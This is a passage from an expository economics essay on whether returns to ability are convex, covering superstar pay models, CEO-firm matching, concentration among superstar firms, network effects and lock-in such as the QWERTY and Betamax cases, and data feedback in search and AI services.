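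The plateau is also absent in Finland. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis using test results for 476,000 Finnish conscripts. His graph of average test scores by earnings is very similar to the Swedish one up to the 90th percentile of earnings, but above that the Finnish line gets steeper. On average, men at the 90th percentile of earnings had scored around the 68th percentile on the test, and men in the top 1% around the 80th. When Terviö instead plotted average earnings by ability, earnings rose across the whole range, slightly faster near the top. His note is a preliminary draft, and the Finnish records replace the highest wages with a common value, though he thinks this would flatten the line rather than steepen it. He calls the difference from the Swedish result a mystery. Perhaps the two countries separate wages from capital income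 differently, or future top earners in Sweden made less effort on the test.

Both tests measure the extreme tail poorly because the nine-point scale that both armies use puts roughly the top 4% into one category. It can't separate a clever engineer from a person with one-in-ten-thousand ability. The Swedish results also cover only men, one country and cognitive skills, as the University of Amsterdam (2023) acknowledges in its announcement of them.

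Chief executives are a useful check because they have power as well as high pay. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the Swedish tests for 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom later ran companies. The median head of a large company (one with assets above $1.3 billion) was in the top 17% for cognitive ability. Psychologists' ratings of traits such as emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility predicted who became a chief executive better than the cognitive test did. When Adams and colleagues combined the ratings, the cognitive test and height, the median large-company head was in the top 5%. But for every large-company head, more than a hundred other men in managerial jobs had a better combination than that median and did not run a large company during the seven years of the study.

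Among chief executives, pay rose with these traits in something close to a straight line. The median large-company head was in the top 0.1% for income, and the three traits accounted for only about a tenth of that premium. This is weak support for convexity, if it is support at all. (Why such jobs pay so much more than the ones just below them is a separate question, about markets rather than minds.)

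### How the data can mislead

A small share of people produce most of the papers, goals and hit records, but this does not by itself show that they are far more able than everyone else, or that output rises much faster than ability. In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis examined 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. In 186 of the samples, a heavy-tailed curve fitted performance better than a bell curve did. James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett argued in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014) that much of this skew came from the choice of measures. For example, most entertainers never receive a nomination for a major award, so a count of nominations is bound to be skewed. They argued that a bell curve is more likely if researchers include the whole range of workers, give them equal opportunities, and add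 up many aspects of the job.

Even when the skewness is real, it needn't come from convex returns. Suppose that at each of Shockley's eight hurdles, a separate coin toss decides whether a scientist is 30% better or 30% worse than average. The one scientist in 256 who wins every toss produces about 12 times as much as a typical colleague, even though nobody is more than 30% better than average at any hurdle and output is strictly proportional to each skill. Past success can also skew output by bringing more money and assistants, which is how several readers of the ecologist's account explain the same laboratory data.

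Other statistical problems make ability look less important than it is. One is restricted range. If ability and output have a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population, the correlation among the most able 5% is only about 0.21, although each extra point of ability raises their output just as much. They differ less in ability, so other factors explain a larger share of the variation in their output. Selection adds to the problem, especially for chief executives. A board that hires a less clever candidate has usually seen some other strength in him, so among those hired, the lower scorers tend to be strong in ways the test missed.

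Measurement error makes this worse, and Agarwal and Gaule mention luck in Olympiad scores as a likely source. If 80% of the variation in test scores reflects real ability, the estimated line relating ability to output will be 20% too shallow across the whole population. Among the most able 5%, where real differences are small but the errors are just as large, the estimated slope would be only a little over a third of the true slope. A straight-line relation would then appear to flatten at the top. Errors of this sort tend to hide steepening rather than create it, so the finding of steeper slopes near the top in Finland deserves more weight than the finding of a plateau.

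### Does intelligence matter more for nations than for people?

In the O-ring arithmetic, one careful worker among careless colleagues adds 4% to output, but replacing the whole team with careful workers adds 51%. The economist Garett Jones built a theory of national wealth on that difference. Collins (2013), in *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development*, presents Jones's model as an extension of Kremer's. It adds a "foolproof" sector, where a less skilled worker gets less done and several can replace one good worker. Within a country, foolproof work limits how far pay can fall for the less skilled, so small differences in ability mean small differences in wages. But a country with few careful workers can't run many O-ring industries, and everybody there is poorer.

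Jones later made the argument in a book, *Hive Mind* (2015), which adds that higher-scoring populations save more, cooperate more readily and choose better economic policies. He and Joel Schneider had earlier estimated that one IQ point goes with about 1% higher wages for an individual, and that this private effect explains only about a sixth of the inequality in (log) income between countries. A theory of this kind appeals to economists because the individual effect is too small to explain the largest gaps. At 1% a point, a difference of 30 points would raise wages by 35%, whereas Kremer in 1993 put American output per head at twenty times that of Bangladesh. Kremer also quotes a historian's finding that, in the early twentieth century, one New England cotton worker did as much as nearly six Indian or Chinese workers on the same machines. In a ten-task O-ring process, a 20% difference in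 skill would be enough to produce that sixfold gap.

But the national scores are poor data. In a 2010 review of the studies behind the African averages, Jelte Wicherts and colleagues found that the compilers had relied on unrepresentative samples that made the averages too low. Wealth probably also raises scores, through schooling, nutrition and health. Terviö reports, for example, that the average Finnish conscript's result rose by about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale, or about six IQ points, between men born in 1962 and those born some thirteen years later, before the army reset the scale. That rise is far too fast to be an inherited change.

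Complementary inputs can also produce enormous income gaps between countries that start with equally able people. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* presents a model in which a problem at any point in a chain of suppliers reduces all output downstream, and incomes can easily differ fifty-fold. An unreliable power supply could be one such weak link. Kremer himself treats skill as partly a result of national circumstances. Education pays better when other people are well educated, so small initial differences between countries can grow into large differences in skill. That undermines the claim that national test scores cause wealth, but not Jones's more general point that an able person's output depends heavily on the people around her. When someone moves from a poor country to a rich one and immediately earns several times as much, that supports Jones's point, but it is equally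 good evidence that better roads, courts and machines raise output.

### Convex, linear or flat

The best case for convex returns comes from mathematics, and even there the curve is gentle. One standard deviation in Olympiad score is associated with about 33% more papers and 59% more citations. Invention looks convex too. Terviö cites Finnish research in which about 7% of men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. Both fields reward people for solving problems that others can't, and a solution counts regardless of who produced it.

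Earnings rise with ability over the whole range, and probably somewhat faster at higher levels, if one trusts the Finnish data over the Swedish. For running a company, the returns to ability look roughly linear, and many other factors affect who gets the job. The relationship is flattest for prestige among the professions, where judges and accountants have passed similar exams and the ability test no longer distinguishes them.

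These measured relations are all less steep than Shockley's eighth power or Kremer's fifteenth. Both models require an advantage in many things at once, across either one person's skills or a whole team's, and a high score on one test doesn't guarantee that. A firm that hired only the most reliable people for all ten tasks would come much closer to the models than any individual does. So would a program that was slightly better at every task and filled all ten places with copies of itself, provided the copies did not all make the same mistakes.

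## Why do slightly better people and firms earn so much more?

The heads of large Swedish companies rank far higher for income than for cognitive ability. One reason may be that pay depends on both ability and how many buyers a person can serve or how much money her decisions affect. Sherwin Rosen built the first formal model of this superstar effect in 1981. Since then, economists have disagreed about whether stars need to be better than their rivals at all, and have applied similar reasoning to chief executives and whole firms.

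### From the concert hall to the recording

Rosen's model depends on two conditions. First, buyers prefer better sellers and can't make up for poor quality by buying more, since a week of mediocre recitals doesn't add up to one outstanding recital. Second, a seller can reach more buyers at little extra cost, as singers could once they made records.

Suppose a town has 10,000 music lovers and 20 singers, each of whom can fill a hall with 500 seats. A listener would pay up to $11 to hear the best singer and up to $10 to hear any of the others. As long as everyone sings live, the town needs all 20, so the best singer charges $11 and the others charge $10, which means she earns 10% more for being 10% better.

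Now suppose all 20 singers can sell recordings that cost nothing to copy. The 19 ordinary singers undercut each other until their price is close to zero. Listeners still value the best singer's recording at $1 more than the others, so she can charge just under $1 and sell to the whole town.

| | Best singer's price | Her listeners | Her income | Each rival's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live, town of 10,000 | $11 | 500 | $5,500 | $5,000 |
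| Recordings, town of 10,000 | just under $1 | 10,000 | about $10,000 | almost nothing |
| Recordings, a million listeners | just under $1 | 1,000,000 | about $1 million | almost nothing |

A singer gives everyone in the audience the same performance. Her income from recordings is the gap in quality between her and her rivals multiplied by the number of listeners, so it grows with the market even if the gap doesn't.

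The economists Lex Borghans and Loek Groot objected in 1998 that cheap copying is not enough to make a star rich. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, illustrates their point with two singers and two listeners, who both value one singer at $1 and the other at $2. Live, the better singer sells one performance for $2. With recordings, she can charge each listener only $1 if she wants to keep them both, so she again earns $2. The arithmetic is right, but the example is a break-even case. Copying raises the best singer's income if the number of halls the market would fill is greater than the value of her performance divided by her advantage over the next best singer. Both numbers are 2 in the example. In the town, the market fills 20 halls and the ratio is 11, so the best singer gains.

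Adler points out another odd implication of Rosen's model, that a star can be both extremely popular and extremely rich only if she is better than the rest by just the right amount. If two singers tie for best, they compete the price down to cost, and whichever of them becomes the star is poor. If one singer is far better than everyone else, she will usually earn more by charging some listeners a high price than by charging all of them a low one.

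Many markets fall between the hall and the recording. A band can add concerts, but each one takes time, and a stadium is a worse place to listen than a moderate-sized hall. Perri (2005), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, works out a case in which price is proportional to quality, z, and the cost of producing q units rises in proportion to q^α, where α is greater than 1. If better quality costs nothing extra to supply, a seller's revenue is proportional to:

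z^(α/(α − 1))

When α is 2, doubling output quadruples its cost, and a seller who is 10% better takes in 21% more. When α is 1.1, doubling output slightly more than doubles its cost. Revenue then rises with the 11th power of talent, so the same 10% advantage brings in 2.85 times as much. This convexity comes from the cost of expanding rather than the seller's talent. But each seller in Perri's model serves only a small part of the market, so a seller has to be much better than the others to take a large share of the revenue.

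### Stars who are no better than anyone else

Moshe Adler proposed in 1985 that stars may have no more talent than many unknown performers. People enjoy music more when they know more about it, and they learn partly by talking to friends and reading the press. Both are easier if the performer is already popular, so fans gain from following the same star.

Suppose all 20 singers in the town are equally good, but each listener gets an extra $1 of enjoyment from following the singer everyone else follows. The most popular singer can charge just under $1 for her recordings while her rivals give theirs away. She earns about $10,000, the same as when she was 10% better, so we can't use income figures to determine which theory is right.

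In Rosen's model, a new singer who is as good as the star can take the market by charging slightly less, but in Adler's model she can't, because a lower price doesn't make up for the fact that listeners' friends have never heard of her. Chance may decide who gets the first few extra fans, though artists also try to buy popularity. Authors have bought copies of their own books to get onto bestseller lists, and musicians have paid disc jockeys to play their records. Once one artist is ahead, people know her work better and may conclude that the others are worse.

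Adler retells a story, uncovered by the scholar Marshall Missner, about how Albert Einstein became famous. In 1921 Einstein arrived in New York with a Zionist delegation led by Chaim Weizmann. Thousands of Jewish New Yorkers met the delegation at the port, but newspapers reported that they had come for Einstein and relativity. After the interviews that followed, he became the public symbol of genius. Missner thought Niels Bohr had contributed just as much to physics. Einstein was still an exceptional physicist, so the story fits the view that a person needs great talent to be a candidate for such fame and luck to be the one chosen.

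Glenn MacDonald suggested in 1988 that audiences may be paying for reliability. In his model, every show is either good or bad, and performers differ only in how often their shows are good. Bad performers tend to drop out, so a long record of good reviews is evidence of reliability, and people will pay more to see someone who has one. A veteran can therefore earn far more than an equally able beginner.

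### What television did to entertainers

Testing any of these theories directly would require a measure of talent. In *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, Koenig (2021) avoided the need for one by studying what happened when audiences suddenly grew. Before television, successful American entertainers typically played to a few hundred people. Early television stations had to film most of their shows live and close to the antenna, so a new station gave local performers an audience at least ten times as large. The need to film locally ended after 1956, when videotape let producers film in one place and broadcast everywhere.

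Koenig compared 722 local labour markets, using census data from 1940 to 1970 on actors, musicians, dancers, athletes and other entertainers. A local television station roughly doubled the share of entertainers who were among the top 1% of American earners, from about 4% to about 8%. The estimated effect on the group just below, between the 95th and 99th percentiles, was half as large, and the true effect may have been zero. Fewer entertainers earned middling incomes. In places that could receive a television signal, the number of entertainers fell by about 13%.

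A licensing freeze helps test whether television stations opened in places where entertainers were about to do well anyway. In 1948 the federal regulator found an error in its model of signal interference and stopped licensing new stations for four years. Some towns that were next in line got no station as a result, and top incomes among their entertainers didn't rise. New stations also didn't raise top incomes among local doctors, engineers or managers. Migration could explain at most a quarter of the effect on entertainers' incomes.

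This is strong evidence that scale magnifies rewards, but weaker evidence that talent decides who gets them. About 60% of the later television stars whom Koenig could trace had already been in the top tenth of earners in 1940, which suggests that people who were already doing well were more likely to become stars. They may have been the most talented or merely the best known, and a larger audience would raise their incomes in either case.

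The gains also disappeared after videotape ended most local filming, and by 1970 places with early stations looked no different from the rest. Korla Pandit, an organist who pretended to be Indian, had been a favourite on the Los Angeles station KTLA but failed to become a national star. By the 1960s he was reportedly teaching the piano and playing at shopping mall openings. Television had magnified his advantage over other organists but had not made it self-reinforcing.

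The Minneapolis Fed describes another model, by Michele Boldrin and David Levine, in which cheaper copying first raises the pay of all entertainers and only later crowds out the less able. Koenig's data come from censuses ten years apart, so they could easily miss a brief period in which everyone gained.

### Matching executives to firms

A chief executive's decision that raises a company's value by 1% is worth ten times as much at a company ten times as large. Gabaix and Landier build on this fact in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). In their model, a manager of talent T adds value proportional to T × S to a firm of size S. Total value is therefore highest when the best manager runs the largest firm, the second best runs the second largest, and so on. Firms' bidding for managers produces this matching and pushes up pay at the top.

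Their calibration uses American data from 2004, when the 250th largest firm was worth about $25 billion and median pay among the 500 best-paid chief executives was $8.3 million. If firm 250 had replaced its chief executive with the best one in the country for a year, at no extra cost, its value would have risen by 0.016%, or about $4 million. Yet the best executive earns 6.3 times as much as number 250. At a firm worth $250 billion, the same 0.016% would be worth $40 million, so a larger firm can afford to outbid a smaller one for a slightly better executive.

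Gabaix and Landier infer the 0.016% from pay rather than measuring what executives do, and they assume that boards pay for talent and judge it sensibly. They also offer a simpler check that relies less on their model. Suppose a better executive would cost firm 250 an extra $25 million. If she could raise the firm's value by more than 0.1%, she would be worth the money, so the firm's failure to hire her implies that she can't. This check also assumes that the board judges talent sensibly. Boards see only track records, which are a noisy guide to talent, so the true differences in talent are probably larger than those the market can detect.

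The model fits recent American history well. Executive pay and the market value of large companies both rose sixfold between 1980 and 2003. The financial crisis then provided a test on new data. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat report in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that firm value fell by 17% between 2007 and 2009, while executive pay fell by 28%. Over the next two years, value rose by 19% and pay by 22%.

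It fits other times and places less well. American executive pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970. In Japan, executive pay didn't keep up with the huge rise in company values during the 1980s, perhaps because Japanese firms promoted their own managers instead of bidding for outsiders. If a larger firm automatically made talent more valuable, pay should have risen more in both cases. The effect seems to need an open market for executives, and possibly a public willing to tolerate very high pay.

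The main rival explanation, often called the skimming view, is that executives take advantage of weak boards. Gabaix and Landier reply that, taken literally, this means the average American chief executive steals about 80% of his pay. But in their own model, if a few badly governed firms overpay, the others have to match them to keep their managers, so everyone's pay can rise even if most boards are honest.

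A third view is that high pay gives executives an incentive to work in the shareholders' interest. Autor (2026) notes in the lecture slides *Superstars and Mediocrities* that this theory and the superstar model both imply higher pay at larger firms. But large firms are harder to monitor, so if incentives were the reason, pay there should depend more on performance. In American data for 1994 to 2008, pay depended less on performance at larger firms. That counts against the incentive theory, but it doesn't show whether boards were paying for talent or giving in to their executives.

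### Superstar firms

Like singers, firms can magnify small advantages. A retailer with slightly better stock-tracking software can use it in every shop it opens. If buyers can also compare prices more easily, more of them will switch to whichever firm offers a slightly better deal. Autor, Dorn and colleagues developed this idea in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), using census data on American industries from 1982 to 2012.

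They found that sales had become more concentrated in all six of the broad sectors they studied. The four largest firms' share of sales rose by about 2.3 percentage points every five years in the average retail industry, and by one point in the average manufacturing industry. The largest firms' sales also grew much faster than their workforces. Between 1972 and 2015, average sales among the 500 largest listed American companies more than tripled after inflation, while average employment grew by about 60%.

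This growth can reduce the labour share, which is the share of value added that goes to workers. In the paper's simplest model, a firm's labour share is α/m, where α is the weight of labour in production and m is the markup, the ratio of price to marginal cost. For example, two firms might both have an α of 0.7. One has a markup of 1.1 and pays 64% of its value added to workers. The other has lower costs and a markup of 1.4, and pays 50%. If the second firm grows from half of the industry's value added to four-fifths, the industry's labour share falls from 57% to 53%, even though neither firm's own labour share has changed.

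Most of the actual decline came from this kind of shift between firms. Autor and colleagues estimate that rising concentration can account for about half of the fall in the labour share (payroll divided by sales) outside finance. They call the estimate highly speculative, and in manufacturing it is only about a tenth for the whole period. They also describe the winners' productivity advantages as modest, which would explain why so much business could move to the best firms without large gains for the whole economy.

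*The Best versus the Rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, 2019) uses company accounts from 24 rich countries for 1997 to 2014 to compare the most productive 5% of firms in each industry with all the others. The productivity gap widened throughout the 2000s. In information and communication services, the log gap grew by as much as 0.6 to 0.9, which would multiply the leaders' relative productivity by about 1.8 to 2.5. In other services it grew by 0.3, a factor of 1.35. In an earlier summary, Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2016) put productivity growth at the leading manufacturing firms at 2.8% a year.

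The top 5% of firms are selected again each year, so the gap can widen even if the same firms don't keep pulling ahead. The firms below the frontier had also slowed down. Productivity grew less in industries where the gap widened more, which would be surprising if the only change had been faster progress by the leaders.

### Better firms or more powerful ones?

A firm might win a larger share of sales because it is more efficient, or because it has found ways to keep competitors out. These are hard to tell apart from accounts alone, since a firm that raises its prices sells the same goods for more money and looks more productive. Andrews and colleagues corrected for this by estimating markups. They found that the leaders' market power had increased in services, but that this explained less than a third of the widening productivity gap.

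Autor and colleagues give other reasons to credit efficiency for the rise in concentration. Productivity and patents grew faster in the industries that became more concentrated. The typical firm didn't raise its markup much, and the average markup rose mainly because firms with high markups grew. Concentration also increased in Europe, where competition authorities had been tougher on large companies than American authorities had.

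The European evidence is disputed. Robin Döttling, Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon argued in 2017 that concentration had been falling there, and they blamed weak antitrust enforcement for the American trend. OECD researchers traced the disagreement to the company database that the three had used, which is less complete than official records. (Andrews and colleagues used the same database for their productivity gaps. Small firms are under-represented in it, so they left out any with 20 or fewer employees.)

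Policy seems to affect how far leaders get ahead. The OECD's *The best versus the rest*, another version of the productivity research, reports that gaps widened most where governments had done least to open markets to competition. If retail and professional services had opened up as quickly as telecommunications, the average increase in the gap might have been up to half smaller. The lead could still have come from efficiency originally. Autor and colleagues say their analysis doesn't rule out that a company could win its market with a better product and then use its position to block newcomers.

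### How long leaders stay on top

A highly concentrated market can still have rapid turnover, because one dominant firm can replace another. But turnover among large American companies has slowed. In 2000, 66% of the 500 largest listed companies had also been in the top 500 five years earlier. By 2015 the figure was 82%. The proportion that had lasted ten years rose from 55% in 2005 to 68% in 2015.

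Even at the higher rate, many firms would drop off the list over a long period. If 82% stayed on it every five years, and each firm had the same chance, only about 14% would remain after half a century. At 66%, fewer than 2% would. The true figures are probably higher, because some firms are safer than others. But staying in the top 500 is much easier than staying first in an industry, so these numbers understate how often leaders lose their position. The data end in 2015, before companies had the AI systems that might entrench the leaders or help others replace them.

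### What winners add and what they control

If the best singer in the town of 10,000 retired, everyone would buy a recording they value $1 less. The total loss would be $10,000, which is almost exactly what she earned. Marko Terviö's model of executive pay has the same property, as Autor explains. If the best executive fell to the bottom of the ranking, nearly every firm would get a slightly worse executive, and those small losses would add up to the pay she lost. A star's pay can therefore match the dollar value she adds. But we can infer very little about the ratio of abilities from the ratio of pay, since the best singer earned vastly more than singers who were only slightly worse.

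In Adler's version, the reward exceeds the added output in dollars too. If fans lost their star, they could settle on another singer who was just as good, so they wouldn't lose much for long. An executive whose high pay reflects a compliant board also earns more than they add. To measure a winner's contribution, we would need to know how good the replacement would be, and neither income nor market share shows that.

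A large share of a market doesn't give its holder much control over other people. The best singer sells to the whole town at 99 cents, but if she raised her price to $1.01, every listener would have a reason to leave. Real companies have more room to raise prices, especially if customers find it hard to switch. Some may also gain power over workers with few other employers to choose from. Autor and colleagues found no sign of this in manufacturing, where average pay per worker didn't fall as industries became more concentrated. But they call that measure crude, and they cite several studies that found lower wages in places with fewer employers. Even a company with every customer in its industry can't tax people, conscript them or ban a competitor unless a government does it for the company.

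## When do network effects lock in an early leader?

The best singer in the town of 10,000 would lose her listeners if she charged two cents too much. A telephone company that served most of the town would be much less likely to lose its customers, because anyone who switched to an incompatible rival could no longer call most of their neighbours. Customers might stay even if the rival's lines were cheaper and clearer. This is a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it.

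### Other people's choices and one's own past

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguish several sources of network effects. Telephone subscribers benefit directly from each other. Buyers of a popular computer benefit indirectly, as DOS users did, because it attracts more software. Repair services are another source. Foreign carmakers at first sold fewer cars in America partly because buyers knew few garages could service them.

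A product can win because buyers expect it to. Suppose 1,000 people are choosing between two messaging services, A and B, and each would pay one cent a month for every other person she can reach. B also has better features, worth $4 a month to each of them. If everyone expects the others to join A, then A is worth about $10 a month and B only $4, so they all join A. If everyone expects the others to join B, then B is worth about $14 and they all join B.

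If the two services could exchange messages, A would be worth $10 and B $14 regardless of what people expected, so the better service would win. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility for this reason, even when it would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to favour it.

Switching costs tie a customer to her own past choices rather than to other people's. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2004) gives the examples of learning a new software package and losing the free flights earned with one airline. Sellers often compete hard for new customers and charge them more once they are tied in, as with cheap printers and expensive ink.

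Switching costs can make large market shares shrink and small ones grow. Suppose two companies each have to charge all their customers the same price. Existing customers will pay up to $12 a month, while 100 newcomers will pay no more than $10 and will choose the cheaper company. A company with 900 existing customers earns $10,800 by charging $12 and at most $10,000 by charging $10, so it keeps its price at $12 and forgoes the newcomers. A company with 100 existing customers earns $1,200 at the high price and $2,000 at the low one, so it charges $10 and wins them. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect.

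### Arthur's random walk

Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled how a market can tip towards one technology by chance. Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an older one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses the one worth more to her at that moment. Some naturally prefer A and the rest prefer B, but every adoption improves the technology chosen.

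In the version in economist Douglas Puffert's survey of the debate, a person who prefers A gets 10 points from A and 8 from B before anyone has adopted either technology. The figures are reversed for a person who prefers B. Every ten adoptions of a technology add one point to its value for everybody. When A is 20 adoptions ahead, its extra popularity is worth two points, which cancels out the other group's preference for B. Beyond that margin, everyone picks A, and its lead can only grow.

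Until then, the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. Let p be the share of arrivals who prefer A, and let m be the margin at which the market locks in. The chance that A wins is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m)

With a margin of 20, a technology that 51% of arrivals prefer wins about 69% of the time, and one that 52% prefer wins about 83% of the time. The technology that 52% prefer still loses about one contest in six, and everyone then ends up with the one that fewer people wanted.

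The margin depends on how strong the network effect is. If each adoption added 0.4 points instead of 0.1, five adoptions would cancel a two-point preference. If each added only 0.02, it would take 100.

| Arrivals who prefer A | A's chance of winning, margin 5 | Margin 20 | Margin 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 55% | 69% | 98% |
| 52% | 60% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 55% | 73% | 98% | over 99.9% |

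A stronger network effect therefore makes a small edge less decisive, because the market locks in before the edge can outweigh luck. A firm with slightly better engineers should prefer a slow contest to the quick one that would suit its weaker rival.

Once the market has locked in, catching up becomes harder with every sale. If A has 500 adopters and B has 200, a person who naturally prefers B by two points gets 58 points from A and only 30 from B. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, points out that a small government subsidy to the loser changes nothing, while a large one may drive the leader out instead.

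Lock-in also requires the gains from adoption to continue. Arthur notes that if they level off, the two technologies may share the market. Suppose each technology stops improving after 50 adoptions, so that a person who prefers B can never get more than 13 points from A. Once B has more than 30 adopters, it gives her more than that, and she will choose it however popular A becomes.

### Can foresight prevent a bad choice?

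Arthur also showed how everyone could end up with the worse technology even if they all had the same tastes. In his example, A is worth 10 points to its first adopter and gains one point for every ten adoptions. B starts at 4 points but gains three for every ten. The first person takes A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody tries B. After 100 adoptions, A is worth only about 20 points, while B would have been worth about 34.

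Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the main critics of this reasoning, argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that someone who sees B's potential has a strong reason to buy the rights to it and pay the first adopters to choose it. On Arthur's figures, subsidies totalling about 63 points would win the first 20 adopters. B's owner could then charge the next 80 adopters a total of up to about 950 points without making A the better deal.

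In that case a cognitive edge helps through foresight, which is worth far more than a slightly better product. But the owner has to be right about B and able to afford the early losses. Puffert replies that in the cases economists discuss, people often couldn't have known which technology would turn out better, and some technologies have no owner who could recover a subsidy.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices can have lasting effects, and that people sometimes regret choices that were reasonable when they made them. They doubt that markets often stay with a worse technology when a better one is known and worth the cost of switching. Much of the disagreement has been about whether the typewriter keyboard is such a case.

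### The keyboard dispute

Christopher Sholes and his partners developed a layout close to QWERTY around 1872, after an alphabetical keyboard kept jamming. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, estimates that Americans had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Rival layouts were appearing, and better mechanisms were removing the original reason for QWERTY. When touch typing arrived, teachers taught it on QWERTY. Employers bought machines that trained typists could use, so new typists learned the layout that employers had. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists couldn't easily retrain, so manufacturers switched to QWERTY. It was becoming the American standard by the mid-1890s.

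David wrote that QWERTY had been the wrong standard. August Dvorak had patented another keyboard layout in the 1930s, and David cited US Navy experiments in which typists' extra speed on it repaid the cost of retraining them within ten days. If that were true, employers had been passing up a large profit for forty years.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no good evidence that Dvorak's keyboard layout was better than QWERTY. Reason magazine's *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular account of the same case, describes how hard it was to find a copy of the Navy's report on its experiment with the two layouts. In that experiment, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak became 75% faster, while 18 who had extra training on QWERTY became 28% faster. But the two groups were measured differently, and one difference alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half.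 Dvorak, who owned the patent, had reportedly run the experiment himself.

A later government test reached the opposite conclusion. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that Earle Strong tested 20 typists in 1956, found those using the Dvorak layout less accurate, and advised the government not to switch. It also argues that QWERTY was an excellent design for its time. On Sholes's machine, two letters were most likely to jam if their typebars hung side by side. A book by Mark Twain contains 146 such pairs with the letters arranged for QWERTY and 2,358 with them arranged for Dvorak.

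Puffert thinks QWERTY is somewhat worse than the alternatives for modern typists, and reports estimates of the difference from 2% to about 10%. Suppose Dvorak's layout is 5% faster and retraining takes 83 hours, as it did for the Navy typists. Someone who types for an hour a day would save about three minutes a day, so she would need nearly five years to recover the time she spent retraining. She has good reason to stay with QWERTY, even if she would have been better off learning Dvorak's layout as a child.

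This also explains why QWERTY has survived on computers, where anybody can rearrange the keys for free. Galbraith and Kay consider its survival a sign that the layout is good enough on its merits, but rearranging the keys doesn't change the typist's habits or the other keyboards she has to use. QWERTY is therefore good evidence that lock-in happens, though it does little to show that lock-in causes much harm.

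British coal wagons are a better example of costly lock-in. Puffert describes research by Peter Scott, who calculated that larger modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But the collieries owned many of the old wagons, the law obliged railways to carry them or pay compensation, and the savings would have been small until most of the old wagons had been replaced. Divided ownership and bad rules, as well as the technology, kept the small wagons in use until the government nationalised both industries after the Second World War.

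Laboratory evidence favours the sceptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts experiments by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who in 2009 found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product. But the participants didn't have to retrain a workforce or replace a railway, so these results are better evidence about whether people can coordinate than about whether they can afford to switch.

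### Half of the pioneers fail

The first company in a market often doesn't gain a permanent lead. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) examined the histories of about 500 brands in 50 product categories and found that almost half of the pioneers had failed. The companies that led their markets early on did much better in the long run, but they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers.

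Earlier researchers had found higher market shares for pioneers, partly because they had left out companies that no longer existed. If half of all pioneers fail and the rest have 20% of their markets, a survey of survivors gives an average of 20%, while the average for all pioneers is 10%. Surveys also asked companies whether they had been first, and people at a successful company may wrongly remember it as the pioneer. Historical research requires a judgment about where a market begins. Scholars have disagreed, for example, over whether Xerox pioneered copiers or followed others.

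Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, list the advantages of entering a market later. Later entrants can use knowledge the pioneer paid for, they face less uncertainty about what customers want, and they may be able to enter with a newer technology while the pioneer is slow to change. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* found, across 36 product categories, that pioneers failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. Pioneers did best where customers cared about variety and worst where customers cared about quality.

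Sony's Betamax video recorder lost its early lead despite a network effect. Liebowitz and Margolis recount that Sony had the American home market almost to itself for nearly two years before the rival VHS format arrived in 1977. VHS used a larger cassette and could record for four hours, enough for a football game, and it was outselling Betamax within months. Film rental later reinforced VHS's lead, but only after Betamax had fallen behind. Most people had not yet bought a recorder, so Sony's head start was too small to outweigh the longer recording time that buyers wanted.

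### How much is more data worth?

Data from users can create another kind of feedback. A search engine can use people's clicks to improve its results, so having more users should make the results better and attract still more users. But each additional click usually improves the results less than the one before.

For a simple statistical estimate, the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Suppose a company's avoidable error, in percentage points, is 100 divided by that square root. If the follower has 10,000 observations and the leader has 40,000, their errors are 1 point and 0.5 points. If the follower has a million and the leader four million, their errors are 0.1 and 0.05 points. The leader still has four times the data and half the error, but the difference a customer might notice has fallen from 0.5 points to 0.05.

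The gains flatten much later for rare cases. If one search in a million concerns a particular rare disease, a company with a million searches has seen it about once and a company with a hundred million has seen it about a hundred times. The larger company may still be clearly better at these searches long after the two have become equally good at common ones. Data about news or prices also goes out of date, so a follower has to keep collecting it even after catching up.

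The benefit of more data eventually levels off, which has the same effect here as in Arthur's model. Once a follower has enough data to satisfy most customers, other differences between the products can keep both companies in business. The feedback threatens competition most early on, or when the follower has too few users ever to collect that much data.

### Are users of AI services locked in?

Chatbots have weaker direct network effects than telephones. A letter drafted by a chatbot doesn't get better when the user's friends use the same service. An AI service may have indirect network effects if software companies write add-ons for the most popular one, and it can learn from what its users ask and correct. But language models learn a great deal from text and exercises that don't come from their users, so having few customers hurts a new AI company less than having few subscribers hurts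 a new telephone company.

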